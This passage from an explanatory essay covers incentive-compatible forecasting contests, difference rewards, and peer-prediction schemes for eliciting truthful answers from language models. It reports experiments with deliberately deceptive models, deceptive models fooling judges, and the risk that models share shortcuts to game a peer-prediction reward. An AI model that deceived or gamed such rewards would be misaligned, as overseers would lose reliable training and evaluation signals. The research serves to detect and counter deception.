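In a forecasting tournament, a prize for the best score makes extreme forecasts worthwhile, and an impartial rule wouldn't fix this. Jens Witkowski and others, in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), prove that no rule can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy unless it picks the winner partly at random.

With a single event and a rule that involves no chance, a forecast can at most secure the prize in some outcomes, such as whenever the event happens. Someone who thinks the event has a 60% probability and someone who thinks it has a 90% probability both prefer to win if it happens, so they have no reason to submit different forecasts.

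Their solution is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance. With two contestants whose Brier scores are $B_1$ and $B_2$, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{B_2 - B_1}{2}$$

This chance falls linearly as the contestant's own Brier score rises, so contestants do best by minimising their expected score, which means reporting their true beliefs. If both contestants believe an event has a probability of 70% and say so, each has a 50% chance. If one says 100% instead, their expected score rises from 0.21 to 0.30 and their chance falls to 45.5%. In the ordinary contest, the same exaggeration raised the chance to 70%.

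The drawback of the lottery is that the better forecaster often loses. The expert who honestly forecast 0.7 for 100 events won the ordinary contest about 98% of the time against a rival who always forecast 0.5. If the lottery uses their average scores, 0.21 and 0.25, the expert wins only 52% of the time.

A second version runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most events. This raises the expert's chance of winning to about 66% with 100 events and 90% with 1,000. But it guarantees honesty only if contestants believe that one event's outcome carries no information about the others. The results of the same election in neighbouring states, for example, would not meet this condition.

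In 2021, Rafael Frongillo and others proposed a compromise in which a contestant's odds of winning the lottery depend more steeply on the total score. If each point of lead in the total Brier score multiplies a contestant's odds by 1.65, the expert wins about 85% of the time, and the forecast that maximises this chance is about 0.68 instead of 0.7. An organiser who can accept this small distortion needs far fewer events to find a good forecaster.

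### Paying agents for their effect on a group goal

Lotteries restore honesty when each contestant has a score of their own. Where agents work towards a common result, a designer can instead measure the result and pay each agent for the difference it made. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed such *difference rewards* for systems of many learning agents. If $G(a)$ is the value of the group's result when the agents take actions $a$, agent $i$ receives

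$$D_i = G(a) - G(a_{-i})$$

where $G(a_{-i})$ is the value without that agent. The second term does not depend on what the agent does, so an agent can raise its own reward only by raising $G$, and by exactly the same amount.

This design would help the platform with 80 sports fans and 20 travel enthusiasts, where three creators all chose sports. Let $G$ be the number of viewers who find a video on their topic. Removing any one of the three creators leaves $G$ at 80, so each earns 0. A creator who switches to travel raises $G$ to 100 and earns 20.

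The two remaining sports creators still earn 0, although the sports fans need at least one of them. If one leaves, the other earns 80. A platform that wants backup creators would have to pay them in some other way. Difference rewards can also leave agents stuck in a poor outcome if improving it requires several of them to change at once, since no agent would gain by changing alone.

The larger difficulty is measuring $G$. If $G$ is a popularity score, difference rewards can create an incentive for uniform marks. In the three-agent rating game, suppose $G$ is the sum of the agents' popularities. When A raises its mark for B by one unit, B's popularity rises by 1/2, and so does A's difference reward. Under count utility, A was indifferent between marks, but now giving everyone a 1 is strictly best. If $G$ instead measured the accuracy of the marks, A would have a reason to look at the work,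 but the designer would need to know the work's true quality.

### Peer prediction between language models

On the hardest tasks for language models, developers may have no easy way to measure a common goal or obtain a trusted answer, and there may be no stronger model to act as judge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tests whether peer prediction can work in these cases.

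In their scheme, several models answer the same question, and a small separate model, the "expert", reads the answers. The scheme scores an answer $A_s$ by how much it helps the expert predict another model's answer $A_t$:

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

If the expert gives the other answer a probability of 10% before reading $A_s$ and 25% after, the score is $\ln 2.5 = 0.92$. If $A_s$ misleads the expert and the probability drops to 5%, the score is −0.69. A reply that never varies should give the expert no information about the other answer, so it should earn about 0. Unlike majority voting, the scheme can score long written answers that never match word for word.

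For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and hid the correct answers from the scheme. Four copies of the open model Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, and one copy had instructions to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about 60 times smaller. The researchers first made a model untruthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge model.

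The scheme also distinguished honest from deceptive answers better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. It still worked well when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert, whereas judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can predict an answer without help, so a misleading hint does little harm to its prediction. A weak expert relies on the hint, so its prediction depends more on whether the hint is honest.

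This advantage has a flip side. In another test, Qiu and colleagues measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, using models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

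With the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower scores. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are usually low, so the change of sign is more worrying than the small size of the correlations. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. A developer would again need some ground truth, in the form of questions with known answers, to test the choice of expert.

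Qiu and colleagues prove that, if all participants share the same background beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for a large and diverse group, but guarantees only that nobody can gain much by deceiving when the others are honest. In experiments with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, the honest models often still scored higher, though the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

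*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proves a stronger result, that honest evaluation is a dominant strategy, for a related scheme in which several models evaluate another model's answers. Honesty can be dominant only in the weak sense of never doing worse than any other strategy, because schemes that only compare reports always have an uninformative equilibrium.

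### Shared training data and the impossibility result

In Qiu and colleagues' proofs, each model has one private answer, which it either reports or distorts. Gao and colleagues' theorem concerns agents that can also report something else they have in common. Models trained on much of the same text may well share such things, including popular misconceptions and habits of style.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random errors would coincide only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Using better models may therefore not make the answers more independent.

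*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all models. If two models' forecasts varied independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2, on events that happen half the time, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

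Copies of one model are an extreme case. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents based on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. For ten agents, this gives

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.68} = 1.4$$

independent forecasters. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%. Qiu and colleagues' theorem for large, diverse groups assumes that each participant's beliefs are an independent draw, so adding copies of the same model would not provide the diversity it needs.

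Shared errors can undermine peer prediction in two ways. In the first, all the models sincerely believe a common myth and report it honestly. The scheme then rewards them as intended, because it elicits beliefs and cannot correct one they all hold. Gao and colleagues' theorem is about the second case, in which models could work out a better answer but earn at least as much by giving one that comes easily to all of them.

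The expert offers some protection because it too has learned from similar text. If it already gives the myth a high probability, another model that repeats the myth hardly improves its prediction and receives little reward, much as in the correction for the pumpkins. But the scheme works best with weak experts, and a weak expert will not have learned every shortcut that stronger models share. The theorem's assumptions therefore seem plausible for language models, at least for shortcuts that the expert cannot predict.

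The experiments have not yet tested this case directly. Qiu and colleagues repeated their tests with models from different families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. The scheme still distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones, so it does more than reward similarity. But the deceptive models had not trained together on the peer-prediction reward, so it could not have led them to a shared shortcut. A more direct test would train several related models on each other's scores for a long time, and use questions with known answers to check whether their scores keep rising after their accuracy stops improving.
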